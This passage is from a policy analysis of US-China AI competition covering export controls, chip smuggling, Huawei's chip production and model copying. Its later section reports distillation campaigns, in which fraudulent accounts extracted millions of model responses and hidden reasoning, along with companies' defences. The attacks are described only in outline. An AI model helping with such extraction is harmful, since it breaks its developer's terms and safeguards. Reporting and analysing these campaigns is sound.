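The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". The rule could still change, because BIS is taking public comments until 19 January. Morrison Foerster expects arguments over how BIS describes the legal status of existing arrangements.

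Congress has been working on laws that would be harder for a later administration to reverse. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access to controlled technology under the main export control law.

Leaders in both chambers of Congress have also agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). One, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and another, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters to check where their chips end up. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the package on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). The defence bill's text came out on 8 December, and the House was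 expected to vote on it as early as that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip measures have a good chance of becoming law.

### Forecasts of what sales would do

In late 2025 the Institute for Progress projected how much compute the United States and China would each add in 2026 under different policies. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, the United States would add 31 times as much as China if there were no smuggling and no sales of advanced chips. If smuggling continued at its usual rate, the ratio would fall to 10. If the United States also sold China an advanced chip then under discussion, it would fall to about two. In one scenario with very large exports, China would add more compute than the United States.

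These ratios imply that smuggling would provide about two thirds of China's new compute. If the United States adds 31 units, China adds one unit without smuggling and about three with it.

Selling chips to China can narrow the gap quickly because chips are scarce, and a chip sold there may be one that an American company would have bought. Suppose the United States would have added 10 units of compute and China one. Diverting 2.7 units to China leaves the United States with 7.3 and China with 3.7, which cuts the ratio from 10 to 1 to about 2 to 1. The January rule tries to prevent such diversion, but while demand exceeds supply, a seller will find it hard to prove that its exports take nothing from American customers.

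The ratio between the two countries' total chip stocks changes more slowly than the ratio between their yearly additions, because both also have chips from earlier years. The table starts with 14 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 2 million in China at the end of 2025. It assumes that the United States adds 22 million during 2026 if it sells no advanced chips to China, and that any sales to China reduce that addition by the same amount. The last column converts the new ratio into months with the formula used for pooling, assuming fourfold annual growth in compute and sixfold algorithmic progress.

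| Scenario for 2026 | Ratio of additions | Ratio of totals at the end of 2026 | Lead from compute, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smuggling or advanced sales | 31 | 13 | 10 |
| Smuggling only | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Smuggling and advanced sales | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The last column compares whole countries rather than companies, so the differences between rows are more useful than the figures themselves. Smuggling shortens the United States' lead by almost two months in the first year, and selling advanced chips shortens it by another four.

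If sales continued until the American advantage in total compute fell from tenfold to twofold, the United States would lose more of its lead. With compute growing fourfold a year and no algorithmic progress, the loss would be 12 × ln(10/2) / ln(4), or about 14 months. If algorithmic progress also multiplied effective compute sixfold a year, the loss would be about six months.

The best-known estimate for the H200 is in McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published after the administration announced its plans in December 2025. McGuire estimates that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would acquire more compute that year than its own factories could supply in any year before 2028 or 2029, even if Huawei made far more chips than most analysts expected. If four Chinese companies shared the chips equally, each could build a data centre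 three times as powerful as the largest then operating.

McGuire calls this a boost of two to three years, but only relative to China's own chip production. Chinese developers also use smuggled and rented chips, and their methods keep improving. If compute inside China would otherwise grow 2.2-fold during 2026, from 2 million H100-equivalents to 4.4 million, three million H200s would raise the final total to 7.4 million. If Chinese methods also improve sixfold a year, the extra chips would bring Chinese models forward by about two and a half months.

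### What happened in 2026

Nvidia never came close to exporting three million H200s. The January rule had already made that impossible, since Nvidia would first have needed to sell six million to American users. By McGuire's figures, it made about 4.5 million AI chips of all kinds in 2025, and only a fifth of them belonged to the H200's generation.

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At about $25,000 each, that would be roughly 100,000 H200s, enough to add about 2% to China's compute and move its models forward by three days. Even if Beijing let in the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, the gain would be only about two and a half weeks. (They would cost about $15 billion, so the quarter's sales can't include most of them.) If all ten licensed companies had received 100,000 chips each, the gain would have been about a month.

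The forecasters' main mistake was to assume that China would buy whatever the United States offered. McGuire thought China's earlier refusal to import H20s was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. When better chips became available, Beijing restricted those too. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on Nvidia's.

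No complete count exists yet of how much compute each country added in 2026. Of IFP's three scenarios, the one with smuggling but few direct sales looks closest to what happened. It may still overstate the US advantage, because Chinese companies also rented a lot of compute abroad.

### Why the controls take time

An export ban doesn't remove the chips a country already has. Suppose new controls halve the compute China adds each year, and its total compute would otherwise have grown 2.2-fold annually. After one year, China would have 27% less compute than it would have had without the controls, and its models would be a month and a half further behind. After two years, they would be more than two months further behind, and the added delay would eventually approach three months.

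Buyers can also stock up before a ban, and chip designers can adapt their products to new rules, as Nvidia did with the H800 and H20. The models that Chinese companies release in early 2027 will be little evidence of the effect of November's rule, because large training runs take three or four months and many will have started before the rule took effect.

It is hard to tell from the record since 2022 how far American chip controls have held China back. The gap between American and Chinese models averaged seven months between 2023 and 2025 and is now about five, so the controls haven't visibly widened it, though they may have kept it from closing. They can't have had much effect on training in the first year, when Chinese companies could freely buy H800s.

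### Smuggled chips

ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 smuggled H100-equivalents adds together figures for 2024 and 2025. The 2024 figure, about 140,000, comes from CNAS, an American think tank, which gives a 90% range of 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, ChinaTalk ran a simulation 200,000 times, each time drawing the unknown quantities from ranges based on news reports and other evidence. The median result was 312,000, with a range of 176,000 to 565,000.

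This result depends heavily on one news story, which reported a plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Before that story, the same simulation gave 240,000. Other schemes of that size may remain undiscovered, so the true figure could easily be higher.

Enforcement has been weak. According to Astral Codex Ten, BIS's enforcement budget is about $50 million a year, enough to buy 2,000 H100s. The Chip Security Act would help by requiring, within a year of becoming law, a way to check whether exported chips have been diverted. The Commerce Department could choose among methods such as inspections, company declarations and signals from the chips themselves. The time a chip takes to reply to a server at a known location can be used to calculate the chip's maximum distance from that server.

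The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, recalled that Nvidia's representatives reacted in private with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

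Even if the technology works, the Chip Security Act could be easy to evade. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a March 2026 version calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random. A smuggler who knew when inspectors were coming could hide chips or bring them back for the day.

### Rented chips

Rented chips probably helped Chinese developers more than smuggled ones did. ChinaTalk estimates that they were renting about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Without those, their models would have been about two months further behind (one to three months across ChinaTalk's range). Without the smuggled chips, they would have been a little under one month further behind. Without either the rented or the smuggled chips, they would have been about three and a half months further behind.

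These figures may understate how much the leaks matter for the best models, because smuggled and rented chips are often newer than the ones China can buy or make. The White House has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, an interview with McGuire. If that is right, Chinese companies can use foreign data centres for large training runs, which ChinaTalk doubted. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, possibly outside China.

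The investment bank Jefferies expects November's rule to reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in 2027, which gives some idea of how fast renting by Chinese companies was growing. At $25,000 for each H100-equivalent, the lost revenue would buy about 2 million of them, twice ChinaTalk's estimate of everything Chinese companies were renting at the end of 2025. Newer chips offer more compute for the money, so the true number could be higher. But some of the lost revenue may come from customers in South-East Asia who have no link to China and want to avoid the paperwork.

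If the rule works, it could hold China back more than the ban on direct sales of Blackwell chips does alone. But Chinese companies will look for replacements. They could buy more smuggled chips, or Beijing could release the H200s in Hong Kong, which would replace more than half of the million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rented at the end of 2025.

### Does scarcity make Chinese developers more efficient?

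Some opponents of the controls argue that a shortage of chips forces Chinese researchers to invent more efficient methods, and that the United States will come to regret the controls. To make up for losing half its compute, a developer would need methods twice as efficient as it would otherwise have had. At the usual rate of sixfold a year, that is 4.6 months of extra algorithmic progress.

A shortage also makes it harder to find better methods, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. If the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, the middle assumption used earlier, halving a developer's compute slows its research by about 30%. Its methods would then improve about 3.5-fold a year instead of sixfold. Scarcity would have to motivate researchers very strongly to make up for this slowdown. Astral Codex Ten doubts that it adds any motivation, since researchers in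 both countries already work as hard as they can on efficiency.

The best evidence that a rival can keep up with fewer chips is that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher than models from Meta and xAI, which probably had far more of them. But Moonshot may have had better chips than people realised, and the White House accuses it of training on data taken from American models. Astral Codex Ten finds that Chinese models are no more efficient than American ones, and that most claims otherwise come from miscounting chips. Moonshot also charges $3 per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) for Kimi K3, which is more than some versions of the leading American models cost.

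Chinese models are about as far behind as the difference in chips predicts, or slightly less. This is further evidence that any Chinese advantage in efficiency is too small to cancel out the shortage of chips. Scarcity is also not necessary for efficiency, since Anthropic has plenty of chips and still trained record-setting models with surprisingly little compute.

DeepSeek is the company best known for doing a lot with little compute, but McGuire notes that it has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, most recently in a technical paper in December 2025. Even if scarcity did lead a Chinese company to a better method, American developers could soon copy it and run it on many more chips.

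### The case for selling

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years that the United States should compete for Chinese customers. In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the market was "a disservice to our country". The Trump administration also worried that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. If Chinese developers can't buy American chips, they will write their software for Huawei's, and Huawei will have more money to improve its chips.

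Supporters of sales also argue that Chinese revenue pays for research on the next generation of American chips. This argument was more convincing when Nvidia had chips to spare. *Secure Line Readout* (2026), published by FDD Action, an advocacy group that favours strict controls, counters that customers elsewhere already want more compute than they can get. Nvidia's own statements support this. When Kress announced the end of H200 shipments, she told investors that strong demand for newer chips would protect the company's overall revenue.

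The argument about Huawei is stronger, because it concerns the long term. A policy that adds two months to the American lead in 2027 could be a mistake if it made China self-sufficient several years sooner. But Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests China will support its own chipmakers whether or not Nvidia is allowed to sell, and Chinese companies can use American chips while they wait for better Chinese ones.

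Both sides of the debate have money at stake. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China. Anthropic, which has campaigned for strict controls, competes with Chinese companies for customers and with Chinese buyers for chips. A financial interest doesn't prove either company wrong, but a government should be wary of relying on either one's estimate of what the controls achieve.

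## How soon could a rival make its own chips?

China already makes AI chips, but it is unlikely to match Nvidia in quality or quantity before 2030. Its factories lack the best lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and it has only begun to make the fast memory that AI chips need. If China had to rely entirely on its own chips and memory in 2027 and 2028, its models might end up about five months further behind than if its compute kept growing at the recent pace. Controls on chipmaking equipment and memory can therefore lengthen a lead, but only later in the decade, because they take years to work.

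### Where China is held back

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, called Ascend. A factory prints their circuits on silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into pieces called dies. An assembly plant then mounts the dies next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply them with data.

The Chinese manufacturer SMIC prints most of Huawei's new dies. Export controls stop it from buying extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet machines instead and has to expose the same layer several times to draw fine enough lines, which is slow and expensive. Epoch AI's study of Huawei's plans finds that SMIC's best process fits half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects that gap to last through 2030, because China probably won't have advanced lithography machines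 of its own before then.

SMIC also discards more of what it makes. In July 2025 Epoch AI reported that fewer than half of SMIC's advanced dies worked, compared with 90% at TSMC. Larger dies are more likely to fail, since a single defect can ruin one. In an example from the Huawei study, a process that yields 70% working dies at the size of a phone chip would yield only 12% at the size of a large AI chip. Huawei shrank its AI dies in 2026, probably for this reason. McGuire notes that the new chips have lower specified performance than their predecessor.

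Memory is currently the tightest limit. Three foreign companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply Nvidia's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), while CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only starting to produce it.

Software is another obstacle. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. Huawei can improve its software without any foreign machines, so export controls do little to slow that improvement. The controls may even speed it up by pushing more Chinese developers to use Ascend chips and find faults that Huawei can fix.

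### Why controls on equipment and memory take years

A ban on parts or machines takes longer to reduce a rival's chip supply than a ban on finished chips, because the rival can keep making chips with what it already has. The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024. By then Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks, which Epoch AI expects to last until some time in 2026. Huawei had also obtained nearly three million dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls, so it didn't yet have to depend on SMIC.

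A ban on new chipmaking machines in 2027 would probably have little effect on Chinese models before 2029. Machines already installed last longer than stockpiles, and production adds a further delay. Epoch AI assumes five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing an AI chip. Controls on chipmaking equipment date from the first Trump administration, but their effect grows as the rest of the industry moves ahead. SMIC still uses a type of process that Nvidia last used for the A100 in 2020.

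Congress is considering such a ban in the MATCH Act, the third chip bill in the annual defence bill. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) reports that the act targets the more advanced DUV machines and gives allies 150 days to adopt matching controls. *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it would also end repairs and software updates for machines already in Chinese factories. Ending this servicing could have an effect much sooner than a ban on sales, because the machines need regular maintenance. McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that the version in the defence bill is softer but would still block sales of several important tools that China can now buy.

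The Dutch government opposes the bill and wants to decide for itself what Dutch companies export. Chinese customers provide about a fifth of ASML's revenue, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter as many as Nvidia. Because Huawei's chips are much weaker, they add up to only 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's H100-equivalents use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Half use a slower type of memory, and the rest use stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

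To see what Huawei could make without foreign HBM, Epoch AI also modelled its output using Chinese HBM alone.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute produced | About 200 times | About 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth produced | 71 times | 32 times |

The gap in total compute is the first row multiplied by the second. CXMT's production of HBM should grow quickly, so Huawei will be able to build many more chips. But by then Nvidia will pair each gigabyte of memory with far more computing power, because it can use TSMC's newer processes and larger packages. Nvidia's faster chips will offset most of what Huawei gains from extra memory. In 2028 Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents, or 1% of Nvidia's output.

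The ninefold figure is the least certain number in the table. It depends on how much memory Nvidia puts in a chip called Rubin Ultra, and reports range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. The 1% figure leaves out chips with slower memory. If Huawei made as many of those in 2028 as in 2026, counting them would raise its output by more than a third, but it would still be below 2% of Nvidia's. Leaving them out matters less for inference, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth.

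McGuire reached a similar conclusion in December 2025 by a simpler method, multiplying forecasts of each company's chip production by the chip speeds in its published plans. Even on assumptions that favour Huawei, the computing power it produces would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. On McGuire's middle assumptions, it would be 1% in 2027. The two studies aren't fully independent, since both rely on Huawei's published plans and compare chips by their rated speed.

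If China has 4.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and its total keeps growing 2.2-fold a year, it will have 21 million by the end of 2028. With no foreign chips or HBM, Huawei and its Chinese competitors might add about 1.25 million a year, for a total of 7 million. If Chinese methods improve sixfold a year, having a third as much compute would put China's models about five months behind where they would otherwise be. A complete cutoff is an extreme case, because some smuggling would surely continue.

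### More optimistic estimates

Some newer reports suggest that China could move faster. Digital Today reports that CXMT plans to devote 60,000 wafers a month to HBM, twice what Epoch AI assumes for the end of 2026. If that doubled Chinese chip output in both 2027 and 2028, China would regain almost one and a half of the five months.

Chinese HBM has been delayed before, however. *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* (Mujtaba) reported that CXMT had postponed HBM3, the generation used in the H100, until the second half of 2026. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November. Huawei was shipping chips with HBM but had not named the supplier. Epoch AI's estimate for Chinese HBM in 2026 may therefore be too high. Tom's Hardware expects volume production by 2027 but warns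 that stacking and assembling the memory could limit supply.

Huawei has also brought forward its next chip, the Ascend 960DT. It is due in the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). In *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, an article in the state-owned Global Times, Ma (2026) reports that this is three quarters ahead of the original target. A better design gives Huawei more compute from each stack of memory but doesn't increase its supply of memory.

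In Epoch AI's optimistic case, China would begin processing 18 times as many high-bandwidth memory (HBM) wafers at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia would still make about seven times as many, even if its output stopped growing in 2028.

Tech Buzz China takes a more favourable view, based on what China needs to train a single good model. It finds Meituan's claimed training run on 50,000 Chinese chips technically feasible, and estimates that the run took about 33 days. The same number of Huawei's newest chips could complete a training run the size of Kimi K3's in about seven weeks, though 50,000 of Nvidia's could do it in five days. A chip shortage therefore needn't stop China from training strong models, but it limits how many experiments Chinese developers can run first and how many customers they can serve afterwards.

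Tech Buzz China also shows that counting H100-equivalents overstates how well Huawei's chips perform in training. On paper, one Nvidia GB300 equals about five of Huawei's newest chips, but it does the work of eight to ten in a large training run and only about three in inference.

### Huawei's plan for 2031

Since SMIC can't print much smaller transistors, Huawei plans to stack one layer of circuits on top of another. It calls this LogicFolding, and by 2031 it aims to fit as many transistors into a given area as a process two or three generations ahead of SMIC's. Huawei first used the method in a 2026 phone chip, which it says has 54% more transistors per square millimetre than the previous one.

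Large AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips, because both layers have to work. In Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer stacks the size of a phone chip would work, but only about 1% of those the size of a large AI chip would. AI chips also produce far more heat. Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030, and Nvidia expects to stack denser circuits in 2028.

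Export controls cover little of the equipment for joining two layers. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company and leading maker of these machines, rose from 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. But the controls cover some of the tools Huawei would need to raise yields or add a third layer, and Huawei's 2031 target probably requires at least three layers.

### What subsidies can speed up

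China's national and city governments pay for much of the growth of its chip industry. The national chip fund, which Beijing set up in 2014, received a third round of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024. Hefei's city government provided 80% of the first 18 billion yuan for CXMT and supported the company through years of losses, according to Sinolytics' *Chinese memory chips*.

This money can pay for factories before they are profitable. CRN Asia's *China's memory makers are playing a long game and it's working* reports that CXMT's capacity for ordinary memory nearly tripled, from 100,000 wafers a month at the start of 2024 to 290,000 at the end of 2025. But subsidies can't buy machines that ASML isn't allowed to sell, and engineers need time to raise yields however much money they have. CXMT also depends less on the state now. Memory prices have soared, and investors valued the company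 at about 500 billion yuan when its shares began trading in 2026.

Cheap electricity makes Chinese chips more attractive. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several provinces had cut power bills by up to half for large data centres with Chinese chips. A discount of that size roughly offsets the cost of the extra electricity that a Huawei site like Horinger needs. But it doesn't help Huawei make more chips, and Huawei can already sell all it makes.

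Beijing also presses companies to buy Chinese chips, most visibly by holding up imports of Nvidia's H200. This gives Chinese chipmakers secure orders and Huawei more users to test its software, but in the short run it leaves Chinese developers with less compute. Requirements to use local suppliers can also slow the chipmakers. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) lists them among the causes of delay in Chinese HBM.

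### Do controls make China self-sufficient?

The main objection to the controls is that they sacrifice a large lead later for a small one now, because they send customers and money to Huawei, which helps China become self-sufficient in chips. The United States could then no longer restrict China's supply.

Huawei owes much of its position in AI chips to export controls, and analysts expect Chinese designers to supply 90% of the domestic market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. But China could reach 90% simply by refusing to import chips, and still have few of them.

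China was already trying to become self-sufficient in chips before the controls. CXMT was founded in 2016, and a 2017 government plan listed hardware as one of the country's main weaknesses in AI. If Beijing would have limited imports from Nvidia anyway, as it did with the H200, the controls did less to push China toward self-sufficiency than the objection implies. But in that case they also took less compute away from China, because Beijing would have turned down some of the chips.

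The objection is stronger against a ban on finished chips, which gives Huawei customers, than against a ban on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which limits what Huawei can make for them. Banning the chips while still selling the machines would be the policy most likely to create a powerful competitor.

The trade would be a bad one only if China at some point had more compute under the controls than it would have had without them. If Nvidia sold China a fifth of its projected output in 2028, roughly China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, China would get nearly 20 million H100-equivalents. That is more than Huawei would make in 2030 even in Epoch AI's optimistic case. Unless Beijing would have refused most of those chips, the controls probably leave China with less compute until at least 2030.

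After that, the answer depends on whether China can build its own advanced lithography machines or make stacked AI chips with good yields. CXMT's results in 2027 will be an early sign, because Huawei can't produce AI chips in very large numbers without Chinese HBM. Whether the trade is worthwhile also depends on when a lead matters most. If AI systems become decisive for security before 2030, an extra few months now could outweigh the harm from a stronger Chinese chip industry later. If they become decisive only in the late 2030s, the United States may have used up its leverage too early.

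## How much of a lead is lost to copying?

A rival with few chips can still benefit from the leader's work by copying it. If Chinese developers copy about half of each American advance, pooling would add two months to the American lead instead of four. Nobody has measured the actual share. There is good evidence that Chinese companies copy American models on a large scale, but much less evidence of how much this improves their own models.

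### Why followers advance and leaders stay ahead

Followers gain from general progress even if they never copy a model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better methods and cheaper chips. Under the "access effect", a given capability costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. Training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Under the "performance effect", a given budget buys a better model each year. The developer with the most compute benefits from this too, so it keeps reaching new capabilities first.

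If a follower has a seventh of the leader's compute and methods improve sixfold a year, the follower can match the leader's present model in 13 months without buying another chip. But by then the leader will have a better model, because it uses the same new methods on seven times as much compute. The follower closes the gap only on tasks with a ceiling on performance, such as reading handwritten digits, where models passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and had almost nothing left to gain.

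The record since 2023 mostly fits this argument. American companies have kept reaching new levels of capability first, and Chinese companies have followed some months later. But Pilz and colleagues also expected the biggest spenders to extend their lead by increasing investment faster than everyone else, and the American lead hasn't grown.

The basic argument assumes that every developer gets new methods at the same time. Pilz and colleagues point out that this is unrealistic because leading companies keep many of their methods secret. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Such secrecy slows followers down, but they can catch up faster by copying the leaders.

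### What copying saves

| Route | What the copier gets | What it must still do with its own compute |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Ideas, often with test results | Test them on its own systems and train a model |
| Staff who change employers | Unpublished methods, and knowledge of what failed | The same, with fewer dead ends |
| Distillation | Examples of a stronger model's work | Train a capable model first, then train it further on the examples |
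| Theft of methods | Working code and training recipes | Carry out the training |
| Theft of weights | The finished model | Run it |

Copying a leader's methods mainly spares a rival the experiments needed to find them. Final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, so a rival that already knew what worked could in principle skip much of the rest. In practice the saving is smaller, since even followers such as MiniMax and Z.ai spend heavily on their own research. According to Pilz and colleagues, by 2023 unpublished methods were spreading mainly through employees who switched companies.

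In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This supplies very little of the text a model needs. If an average exchange contains 2,000 tokens, 20 million exchanges come to 40 billion tokens, while large models start by training on more than ten trillion. The copier still has to pay for that first stage, but it saves the work of producing good examples of reasoning, programming and other difficult tasks.

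Stealing a model's weights saves a rival more than any other kind of copying. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each would take only about four and a half hours to send over an ordinary one-gigabit connection. But a country with a seventh of the leader's compute could run only about a seventh as many copies. It also wouldn't have the leader's next model, so the lead would start to grow again unless it could steal that one too.

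### What is known about distillation

The most detailed accusations are in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). The company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for only about 150,000.

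Later figures were larger. In a June 2026 letter to two senators, Anthropic said that almost 25,000 accounts linked to Alibaba had extracted 28 million Claude responses in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. In September, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The two counts cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together. Anthropic also tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

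Anthropic can see the traffic on its own systems, but outsiders can't check its counts or how it traced the accounts to particular companies. OpenAI's evidence has the same weakness. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in July 2026, to extract the reasoning that OpenAI's models write out while working, which the company hides from users. OpenAI linked part of the operation to Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

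The US government went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a report by the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies named six Chinese companies, called distillation the "critical core" of their model development, and said the Chinese government likely knew about it. Some details are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 that August. They may mean later versions of the DeepSeek models. They also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Kimi K3 came out only 37 days after Claude Fable 5, and a large training run takes three or four months, so that data can only have affected the last stages of training.

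DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed covered them. In September, China's commerce ministry called the agencies' allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate, since developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones. It objects to companies using fraudulent accounts to distil a competitor's model in breach of its terms of service.

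A House committee held a hearing on the subject, "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", on 16 April 2026. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified that the campaigns were serious and that the United States should prevent them, but that they "do not fully explain" Chinese progress. He argued that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese companies have published real innovations. One is DeepSeek's method for processing long texts with less computation, which Z.ai has adopted.

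The best evidence that distillation matters comes from people close to the Chinese companies. A source familiar with Moonshot told Reuters in November that American safeguards against distillation had slowed the company's work, Constantin reports. Z.ai missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, partly because of the same safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). These sources are anonymous, but unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, they have no obvious reason to exaggerate how much Chinese companies copy.

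### Attempts to stop it

So far the companies have done more than the government to prevent copying. OpenAI described its defences in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026). O'Shei reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) that attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also trained smaller models on programming and defensive security tasks, and found that they learned more from exact reasoning than from summaries. The experiment shows why copiers want the hidden text, but it didn't measure how much any Chinese model gained from it.

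Blocking one source may send copiers to another. After OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their defences, Moonshot reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta. The switch helps the leaders only if the replacement models are weaker. If the best unprotected model is three months behind the frontier, copiers will work from material that is three months older.

The US government has taken limited action against distillation. By May 2026 the White House had published a memo on it, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill to address it, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese AI company on the Entity List over distillation. American firms need a licence to supply companies on that list. An article in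 Just Security recommends using the list along with new sanctions, because technical defences have not been enough. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) doubts that the United States can stop distillation.

### How copying caps a lead

If a rival could copy everything about a new model within three months, the lead could never exceed three months, no matter how much more compute the leader had. In reality, copying probably transfers only some of a model's abilities. Suppose a share s of them transfers after a delay of d months. The rival has to develop the rest itself, which takes it T months because it has less compute. As long as d is shorter than T, the average lead is

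lead = s × d + (1 − s) × T

The table uses a copying delay of three months. As before, compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve sixfold.

| American advantage in compute | Lead with no copying | Lead if half transfers | Lead if everything transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 times | 7.3 months | 5.2 months | 3 months |
| 21 times | 11.5 months | 7.2 months | 3 months |
| 100 times | 17.4 months | 10.2 months | 3 months |

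The first row is roughly the present ratio between the two countries' compute. The second triples it, as pooling would in the middle estimate. Pooling adds about four months to the lead if nobody copies, two months if half transfers, and nothing if everything does.

The middle column starts close to the measured lead of about five months, but other assumptions fit that figure equally well. A fourfold advantage with no copying gives a five-month lead, and so does complete copying after a five-month delay. So we can't tell from the measured lead alone how much pooling would add.

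Moonshot's situation suggests that both compute and copying matter. The company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its rented chips abroad, so copying probably doesn't give it everything it needs. But better safeguards against copying have also slowed it down, which means compute isn't the only constraint. The copying delay also varies. DeepSeek released R1 a few months after OpenAI's first reasoning models, while Chinese companies took 14 months to match GPT-4.

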